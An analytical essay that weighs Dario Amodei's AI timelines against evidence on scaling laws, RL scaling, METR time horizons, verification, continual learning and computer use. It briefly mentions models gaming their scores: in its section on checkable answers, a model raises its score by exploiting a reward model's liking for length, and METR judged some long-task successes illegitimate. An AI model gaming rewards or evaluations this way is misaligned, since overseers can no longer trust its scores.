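Amodei bases his dates mainly on a trend he expects to continue. For about a decade, AI models have improved as developers trained larger ones on more data with more compute. In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that he and his co-founders were among the first to measure the trend, and he called what followed a "smooth, unyielding increase" in cognitive ability. The most precise measurements of this increase can't be used to predict dates, so any forecast of dates has to rely on much rougher ones.

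### The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis

Patel asked what the scaling hypothesis was now that so much training was reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that he still held the one he had in 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever new techniques matter much less than researchers think, and that only a few things matter a lot. In the interview, he recalled seven of them:

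1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality and distribution of the data, which has to be broad.
4. The length of training.
5. An objective that "can scale to the moon".
6. Two final factors (the sixth and seventh), which concern normalization and conditioning and keep training numerically stable.

The objective is the task that training makes the model better at. Predicting the next token scales well because any text supplies examples that nobody has to label. Amodei says the objective in reinforcement learning, which is to reach a goal, also scales well. Numerical stability matters because a large model passes numbers through many layers of calculation. If each layer made them 10% larger, a hundred layers would make them almost 14,000 times larger, and the model would learn nothing useful.

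Amodei said GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document. OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, so he may have written the document slightly later than he remembers, but it still came before Richard Sutton's March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs that relied on expert knowledge of the game. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that scale with computing power.

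Amodei called the two hypotheses "basically the same". Both play down clever techniques, but Amodei gives much more weight to data. Sutton warns against building in what people already know, and a model trained on trillions of words of human writing absorbs a great deal of that knowledge. This helps explain why Sutton is skeptical of large language models, even though many of their developers cite his essay.

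The hypothesis is also hard to refute. If a developer adds compute and the model does not improve, a defender can reply that the data was too narrow or the objective was poor. The hypothesis also lists ingredients without specifying how much a given amount of compute will improve a model, which is what scaling laws measure.

### The scaling law for pre-training

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the best-known early version. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author who guided the project. They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion weights on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, varying the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute. They then measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token of text it had not seen. With enough data and a model of the best size for the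 compute, the loss followed

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop-days. (One petaflop-day is the work of a computer that performs a million billion operations per second for a day.) Because the exponent is so small, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%.

If a model has a loss of L, the geometric average of the probabilities it gives to the correct next token is e^(−L). The formula gives the following values, the later of which are extrapolations beyond the largest models in the experiment.

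| Training compute (petaflop-days) | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 18.7% |

Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. If the compute for the largest training run tripled every year, as Amodei says the industry's total does, an increase that large would take between 12 and 13 years.

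The regularity has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later studies and reports an exponent near 0.05 in nearly all that fit this simple formula. It also describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company that can do this can estimate a model's loss before paying to train it.

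But the loss cannot fall to zero, because some text is unpredictable, such as the name a novelist picks for a new character. Researchers therefore often add a floor:

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because different experiments give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their data but wrote that it had to come eventually.

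### Why the law does not give a date

Nobody can use this formula to predict when models will do Nobel-level work, because nobody knows what loss such work requires. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that the constants in their formula have no fundamental meaning, since they depend on how the developer splits text into tokens.

The loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens in a scientific paper are routine. Suppose a proof runs to 1,000 tokens and its one original idea takes up 20. A model can lower its loss by predicting the other 980 slightly better while still being unable to come up with the idea. A very small improvement in the average could also reflect a large gain on those 20 tokens. A perfect predictor of human writing would not necessarily do better science than the humans who wrote it, which is one reason developers add reinforcement learning.

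In his essay, Amodei reaches a date differently. He recalls that three years earlier AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. Now some of the strongest engineers he knows hand it almost all their coding. He concludes that if the exponential continues, AI must overtake people at nearly every kind of task within "a few years". This is a reasonable inference from such fast progress, but the scaling law adds little to it beyond some reassurance that progress will not stop suddenly. He bases the estimate of "a few years" on his judgment of how far models have come and how far they have to go.

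### Whether reinforcement learning scales the same way

Patel objected that the public could see the pre-training trend across many orders of magnitude of compute, but that for reinforcement learning (RL) "there's no publicly known scaling law". Amodei cited the log-linear math contest scores that other companies had published. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks, but gave no numbers.

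OpenAI had published a graph of this kind in September 2024 for its model o1. Accuracy on the AIME, a contest for strong high school students, rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute, though OpenAI did not disclose the amounts of compute. In his 2025 essay "How Well Does RL Scale?", the philosopher Toby Ord used such graphs to estimate how much compute further gains would take. He found that scores rose about half as steeply with more RL training as with longer reasoning on each question. An improvement that takes 100 times as much reasoning would therefore take 10,000 times as much RL training. So the trend Amodei describes could be real but become too expensive to follow for long.

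Patel's statement was also slightly out of date. Four months earlier, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had reported experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, most of them on a model with 8 billion weights. The model practiced on about 53,000 math problems, apart from 1,000 that the researchers held back to test it. Every 100 training steps, it tried each of these 1,000 problems 16 times, and the researchers recorded its pass rate. The results fit a curve that levels off:

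R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, and it closely predicted the second half.

The middle of the curve is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so it can look like the rise Amodei describes, in which the score grows with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. If B is 1, the model has made 9% of its total gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M, 91% at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M. The first two tenfold increases each add 41 percentage points and the third adds only 8, so a company that had measured only the first two could honestly report a straight line.

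Whether the ceiling can move matters more for the forecast. In the formula, A applies to one model and one set of training data, and Khatri and colleagues found that it also depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, which fits with Amodei's inclusion of numerical stability on his list. Several other refinements made training faster but barely changed the ceiling. A larger model had a higher ceiling, and according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), it matched the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer who reaches a ceiling can therefore look for a way to raise it, but the formula does not predict how often this will work.

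Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived both the straight line and the leveling-off curve as approximations to the same process. How well the fitted curves predicted later training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. When they trained two models with RL on the same math problems, both got better at math, but on many other kinds of task one improved while the other got worse.

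Each model then got 1,024 attempts at every problem. The trained models were usually more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but often solved fewer problems in total than before training, especially in math. This suggests that RL partly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. There were exceptions, such as a planning task that one model had rarely managed. Training raised its success on the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. These were small models with only 200 steps of training, so the results may not hold for the models Anthropic sells.

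The public evidence supports a weaker claim than Amodei's. RL improves models predictably over a limited range of compute, on tasks similar to their training tasks. Pre-training follows a simpler scaling law over many more orders of magnitude of compute. Anthropic may have better evidence, but it had not published any when Amodei cited it.

RL may also have improved models unusually fast because developers started with so little RL compute. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used only 3.75% as much compute on RL for its model R1-Zero as on pre-training, and that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Starting from 3.75%, a developer can multiply RL compute by about 27 before it equals pre-training compute. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

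### Whether a real learner would need so much data

Patel also raised an objection with Amodei that he attributed to Sutton. Sutton's argument, as Patel paraphrased it, is that something that truly learned as humans do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, or custom-made practice environments for Excel and web browsers, so developers must be scaling the wrong thing.

Amodei accepted that there was "a genuine puzzle" in why models need so much more text than people do, but guessed that it did not matter. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years, and a trillion words is more than 4,500 times as much. Amodei explains the difference by saying that a model starts as random numbers, while a human brain starts with structure that evolution gave it. He places pre-training and RL somewhere between human evolution and individual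 learning. He places in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its input, between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

The comparison is useful but does not fully answer the objection. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte, so it cannot hold anything like the knowledge in trillions of words. Humans must therefore inherit a very efficient way of learning, which Sutton thinks language models lack.

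Patel asked why companies build so many practice environments if models can already learn on the fly. Amodei said Anthropic did not aim to teach every skill this way. He compared RL with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of fiction and GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web, and GPT-2 generalized much better.

A model that learns inefficiently can still become very capable where data is plentiful or a computer can generate it, as in math and programming. Inefficiency is a bigger obstacle where experience is scarce. No developer can collect a trillion examples of major scientific discoveries, so Amodei's argument requires that practice on other tasks also improve a model's ability to make them.

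### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizons are the most useful public measurements for estimating dates. In March 2026, METR described a collection of about 230 tasks from about 80 families, mostly in software and research. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, using timed attempts where it has them. A model usually tries each task eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

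METR then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs and k sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The AI itself may take much more or much less time than the human. Nor is the horizon a hard limit, because the model also fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones.

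Amodei rounded down when he gave Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as four hours. METR's estimate was 4 hours 50 minutes, according to the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, but the pace had picked up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought a large increase in RL might produce a sudden jump, perhaps to eight hours by August 2025, but it did not. Progress was faster than before but still fairly steady, as one would expect from Amodei's hypothesis.

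### Dates from the trend

If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, it will reach H after d × log₂(H/H₀) months. A month-long task, about 167 hours of work for a full-time employee, is a fairly demanding reading of the "hours, days, or weeks" in Amodei's definition. A four-hour horizon would have to double about 5.4 times to reach 167 hours.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Going from a 40-hour week to a working month would take only about 2.1 more doublings.

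| Starting point | Doubling time | Months to a 167-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, January 2026 | 7 months | 38 | March 2029 |
| 4 hours, January 2026 | 4 months | 21.5 | November 2027 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | 14 | February 2028 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 | July 2027 |

Amodei's hunch of one to three years runs from February 2027 to February 2029. When he spoke, month-long tasks were projected for a little before the middle of that period at the faster pace and just after its end at the slower pace. By November 2026, they were projected for the middle even at the slower pace. Progress had also surprised people who follow these measurements closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls forecasting in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five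 chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By March she already considered that forecast much too conservative.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that growth in time horizons will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of the compute budget. Time horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year, while total compute is growing about threefold per year. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

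### How far to trust these dates

METR's estimates for the best models are very uncertain. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that even its enlarged collection had few tasks the newest models could not do. Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, a month-long horizon would be 20 months away if the current horizon is 5.3 hours and about five months away if it is 66 hours. METR added longer tasks in November, so its new estimates are not strictly comparable with the old ones.

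Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months. The doubling time itself could be biased if METR tended to have stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

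Doublings of an AI's time horizon may not all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between about 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years overstates their improvement. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, which makes the more recent doublings easier to trust.

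The choice of 50% reliability makes a bigger difference. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's May 2026 risk report put the best public models' time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success but only 1.5 hours for 80%. This gap is three doublings, and it was not closing. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in June 2028, about 11 months after reaching 50% in July 2027. If horizons double every seven months, models would reach 80% in November 2029, after the end of Amodei's three years. METR also reviewed successful attempts at tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, so the horizons are somewhat too long if the scoring counted those attempts.

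These figures come mostly from tasks whose results can be checked, and models did worse when METR tested them on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, for example, that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Ordinary work inside AI companies also looks harder than the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons by converting other benchmark results into METR's units, so they are less reliable than direct measurements. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. That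 would move 80% reliability on month-long tasks from June 2028 to about the end of 2029. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend. If this continues, the delay will be longer, and the one-to-three-year hunch will look too early even though the benchmark trend supports it.

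## Two weak points: tasks that are hard to check, and learning on the job

METR's time horizons come almost entirely from tasks that a computer can grade and a model can finish in one go. A country of geniuses would have to do other kinds of work too. Amodei told Patel that his main technical doubt, which accounted for 5% of his forecast, was about tasks whose results nobody can check reliably. Patel was more worried that models do not learn on the job, and he kept returning to this in the interview.

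### Why it helps to have a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more likely, so its results are only as good as the scores. For a math problem with a known solution, the score is 1 if the model's final answer matches and 0 if it does not. A program can check millions of answers with very little computing power, and a confident tone doesn't affect the score.

An essay has no correct answer to check it against, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people would like a response. It learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Its predictions are noisy, and the model being trained can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, for example by writing longer answers if the reward model overrates length.

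Checkable tasks can also be hard to learn because successes may be rare, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of one in a thousand and 64 attempts, this is about 6%. The rest of the time, every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Automatic checks also tend to measure quality narrowly, since a program can pass its tests and still be hard for the next engineer to work with.

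Amodei's three examples are hard to check for different reasons. Fully testing a plan for a Mars mission means flying it, which takes years and billions of dollars. A simulator can check the trajectory and the fuel, but not dangers its designers overlooked. A laboratory can find out fairly quickly whether a CRISPR enzyme cuts DNA in the right place. It was much harder to see that the odd repeated sequences Japanese researchers reported in bacterial DNA in 1987 were worth studying. Anyone grading the decision to study them would have had to wait until 2012, when scientists showed that the CRISPR system could cut DNA at a place they chose.

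Better simulators and faster laboratories could allow automatic checks on parts of the first two examples. But a novel will always need a judge, because good readers disagree and no later event settles whether it is good.

### Whether skills carry over

Patel thought Amodei's emphasis on verification showed "a lack of belief that these models are generalized". He said people become good at things whether or not anyone can verify the results. Amodei replied that he was confident because models were already generalizing from tasks that can be checked to tasks that cannot, but he gave no measurements.

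He relied instead on his analogy with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and expects generalization to improve again as developers add more kinds of task to reinforcement learning. But GPT-2's training text included poems and recipes, which helps explain why it could continue a poem or a recipe. Developers cannot easily add tasks that lack a reliable check. A closer analogy would be a GPT-2 trained on everything except poetry and then asked for a poem. OpenAI did not run that experiment, though GPT-2 might well have managed, as it did with the house prices.

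Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran something like it on a small scale. They used the same algorithm to train copies of a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on competition math, others on questions from many academic subjects or on open-ended chat requests. The score came either from a checker that compared the final answer with the correct one, or from a reward model that evaluated the whole response without access to the correct answer.

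| Training | Math (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Math, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, answer checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Math, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half math, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
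| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The open-ended scores show how often another AI preferred the copy's response to one from a reference model. This table gives both Amodei and Patel some support. Checked math practice raised the copy's AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9% without any practice on chat requests. That was only 45% of the gain from chat practice, though on Arena-Hard the share was 71%. More checked practice did not close the gap, since a model that another team trained on 46 times as many checked questions scored 30.3%.

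Skills carried over much better in the other direction. The copy that practiced only on chat did about as well at math and code as the copy that practiced on math, though slightly worse on the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already encode some idea of correct reasoning. If so, developers can train directly on open-ended work and lose little in math and code, instead of relying on skills to spread from math to everything else. Amodei's account of the scaling hypothesis allows for this, since he mentioned "more subjective rewards" alongside the objective ones.

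The experiment was limited to small models, and its reward model and AI judge may favor the same kinds of responses. The gap did remain after an adjustment for length and formatting, at 77.0% against 62.8% on Arena-Hard. But a chat response is about a page long, and a model that writes good pages may still be unable to write a coherent novel.

### Written criteria and AI judges

Developers can also break the judgment into parts. Someone, often another AI, writes a list of criteria for each task, called a rubric, and a grading model decides whether a response meets each one. If cⱼ is 1 when the response meets criterion j and 0 when it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion, the reward can be

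r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Suppose a rubric for answering a patient's question gives a weight of 5 to naming the likely illness, 3 to telling the patient when to go to hospital, and 1 to avoiding jargon. An answer that does the first two but is full of jargon scores 8/9. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary checkable task is the special case with a single criterion, that the answer is correct. Seen this way, tasks differ in how fully someone can write down in advance what makes an answer good.

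By June 2026 there were enough such experiments for a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). It reports that one team combined automatic checks on closed problems with rubrics on open-ended questions and did better than with either alone. Others used rubrics on math too, to penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. The benefit of combining methods may depend on how it is done. When Yin and colleagues combined a checker for math with a reward model for chat, the resulting model had the best math score in their main comparison, 81.0%, but scored 46.5% on AlpacaEval, below the 54.0% reached when the reward model scored everything.

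Rubrics suit work that experts already know how to grade, which includes a large share of white-collar work, such as medical advice, legal memos and business reports. They are much less help with Amodei's examples. Before CRISPR existed, nobody could have written criteria that would distinguish a proposal for it from the many ideas that lead nowhere. A grader can reward the habits of good scientists, such as ruling out other explanations, but those habits may not lead to discoveries.

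The largest models show a similar unevenness. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 for the hardest technical work. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 still did better on two tests of professional work in which a judge grades the finished product, and he prefers it for editing. If skill at hard technical problems carried over fully, the stronger model should have done better here too. The differences could also come from style, or from how Anthropic divided its training effort between the models.

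Some of the evidence favors Amodei. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, including on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. Amodei had told Patel that robot control might emerge this way, as a by-product of training on video games, simulations or computer screens. This is impressive generalization, but it is between tasks that are easy to check, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. It is little evidence that skills will also spread to tasks that are hard to check, such as writing a novel.

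### Patel's case for learning on the job

Patel said a new employee is often not much use for the first few months, then becomes very valuable after learning how the place works. His video editors improve this way, but a model that picks clips for him will do no better next month, however often he corrects it. He was "a bit skeptical" that AI would change the world very much unless it could learn on the job.

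Amodei pointed to coding, where people's main complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did not include its lack of a year's experience at the firm using it. Patel thought coding was a special case because few other jobs have anything like a codebase, which records what earlier programmers decided and which a model can read in minutes.

Amodei took this as support for his view. If reading the codebase gives a model everything a human would have learned in six months, then learning on the job only requires putting the right material into the context, the text a model can read while it works. That is a good answer for programming, but it implies that Patel is right about other work. Nobody has written down why an editor cuts one joke and keeps another, and the editor may not be able to explain it. Employers could record far more than they do, and AI gives them a reason to, but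 they would still miss what people know and can't explain.

More broadly, Amodei argued that the country of geniuses might not need this ability. Training already gives a model much wider knowledge than any person has (he mentioned samurai history, baseball and low-pass filters), and he thought this alone might make models better than people at everything. In-context learning would add to it. He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, though "a little weaker and a little short term", and said that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. He thought the two together "may just be enough". He also saw "a good chance" that Anthropic or someone else would solve continual learning within a year or two.

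His estimate for a million tokens is about right. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, or a little over six working days. But someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 5.5 million words in six months, or some 7 million tokens, not counting anything else they see. To match what an editor learns in the first six months from context alone, a model would need a context several times longer than a million tokens, and would have to learn from it as well as a person does.

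### What a long context costs

Amodei said one way to let models learn on the job is to make their contexts longer. He called this "an engineering and inference problem" (inference means running a finished model) and said it didn't need new research. He admitted he could no longer follow the details.

A language model looks back at earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. To avoid recalculating everything for each new word, it keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. This store is the KV cache, and its size in bytes is

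2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where the heads are parallel copies of the mechanism in each layer. A medium-sized model might have 80 layers and 8 heads that store 128 numbers of two bytes each. This comes to about 328,000 bytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one customer's conversation would fill four of them, and a context of 10 million tokens would fill 41. Developers have ways of compressing the cache, but without them the cost grows in proportion to length.

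The amount of computation grows even faster. If the model compares each token with every earlier one, T tokens require about T²/2 comparisons, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many.

Patel's other worry was quality. Contexts had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, he said, and had then stayed at roughly that level, while users reported that models got worse as they filled up. Amodei blamed a mismatch, in which a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. There is also a reason in the mathematics of attention. The model divides a fixed amount of weight among the earlier tokens. If one relevant token has a score s and N irrelevant ones each have a score of 0, the relevant token gets

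e^s / (e^s + N)

of the total. To keep half the weight, s has to equal the natural logarithm of N, which is 6.9 for a thousand irrelevant tokens and 13.8 for a million. The model must therefore pick out what matters much more sharply in a long context, and it can learn to do this only from long examples. Patel asked whether long examples would leave compute for fewer of them, but moved on before Amodei could answer.

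So far, Amodei looks right about finding things in a long context. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives results on a test that hides eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce its response to one of them. With between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, against 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retrieval over this range has gone from unreliable to nearly perfect, apparently without a fundamental change to language models. But retrieval doesn't necessarily amount to learning on the job, since an editor could quote every email Patel has sent and still not know what he likes.

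### Progress on memory and continual learning

Developers have made more progress with notes than with longer contexts. When a coding agent fills its context, it usually summarizes the work so far and starts again, and each summary may lose why an earlier fix failed. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep running notes and search everything that has dropped out of its context. The notes are close to the written memory that Patel credited for progress in coding, except that the agent writes them. They also carry over to a new model, which matters when companies release one every few months.

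Researchers published at least seven tests in 2025 and 2026 of whether agents improve with experience. One of them, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), measures gain, which separates what a system learns during the test from what it could already do. Its tasks include software engineering, forecasting epidemics and querying databases. The agents often drew too much from the latest example or failed to reuse what they had learned from an earlier one. Systems with specially designed memories did worse than models that simply kept the earlier material in context.

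This last result is good for Amodei because plain in-context learning beat the cleverer methods, as one would expect from his scaling hypothesis. But it weakens the case that letting today's models keep notes will make them as capable as experienced employees, because an agent can write down the wrong lesson and then keep applying it.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in October with newer models. It tested eleven versions of leading models in 17 configurations on long sequences of tasks that resemble office work alongside people, and still describes continual learning as a key challenge. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) examines continual learning in AI research, where an agent forms hypotheses, edits and runs code, and picks a final solution on a fixed budget. The paper measures whether work on earlier problems changes how the agent starts,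 what it explores and how well it does in the end.

Over shorter periods, models have become much better at learning something new. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules by playing. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. OpenAI had used its own harness with two settings changed. A score of 62.7% is still far better than anything available in February, but a person who had worked out the rules would not need particular software settings to show it.

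All these systems learn without changing the model's weights. Changing them is harder because training on new material tends to overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A company would also have to keep a separate set of altered weights for each customer. Richard Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, because he thinks the world is far more complex than any model of it and whatever a model learns in training will need constant correction. He thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Amodei agree that continual learning is solvable, but Sutton expects it to take new algorithms, and Amodei thinks his country of geniuses may arrive without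 continual learning.

Ten months into Amodei's two years, nobody has publicly shown a model that improves over months on the job the way a good employee does. One could still arrive by February 2028. The benchmarks suggest that the hard part is deciding what to learn from experience, and longer contexts do not obviously help with that.

### Computer use

Amodei said that, besides learning, models had to become "masters at using the computer" before they could do a job like video editing. He called their failure to do so one of the things "actually blocking deployment". He recalled OSWorld scores rising from about 15% to 65–70%, which was roughly right. GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026) gives 14.9% for Claude in 2024 and 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out around the time of the interview.

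People completed about 72% of OSWorld's tasks, so models had just reached the human level. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed it in March with 75%. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 83.4% by September. It also divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals to see where agents go wrong. Opus 5 scored 75.7% on these goals. Typical failures included clicks in the wrong place and actions unrelated to the goal.

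Scores dropped sharply when researchers made the tasks longer. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reported in July that the best model completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld's second version. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on an offline part of the same test, but that score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so the two numbers do not measure progress between July and September. They show how far apart partial and full success can be. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes 21% of tasks with 30 steps that must all succeed (0.95³⁰). An employer who has to find and repair the failed step may save little time.

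Steelman Labs also argues that agents avoid the screen where they can, reasoning at great length to find ways around a click, and that larger models will not fix this. Newer results count against that prediction. GPT-6 Astra located the right item on a crowded professional screen 92.7% of the time, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, down from 75. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, for less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had published a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model's score is about 64.5%.

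Furze (2026), an education consultant, used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra for chores while writing *Computer Using AI is Solved*, and concluded that computer use was "for the most part" solved. That is probably fair for short tasks with someone nearby. It goes too far for the week-long assignments in Amodei's definition, where even a small error rate can cause much more damage.

Computer use improved so quickly partly because developers found ways to check a large part of it, even though it had seemed to depend on general competence. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes how to generate practice tasks automatically, each with a program that inspects the state of the computer. The program must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for a finished example. A second stage looks for cases where the program would accept a result the instruction did not ask for.

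### Whether barriers dissolve

Towards the end of the discussion, Patel made a more general objection. He said that hardly anyone talked about continual learning a few years ago, and that people noticed it was missing after models became experts in many fields but still could not do most jobs. He asked why some other missing piece of human intelligence wouldn't turn up once developers add continual learning.

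Amodei answered by pointing to critics' earlier claims that models could handle syntax but not meaning, found only statistical correlations, and could not reason. He recalled these barriers "dissolving within the big blob of compute" and thought continual learning might also turn out not to be a barrier. He acknowledged that some barriers were real, such as the need for data.

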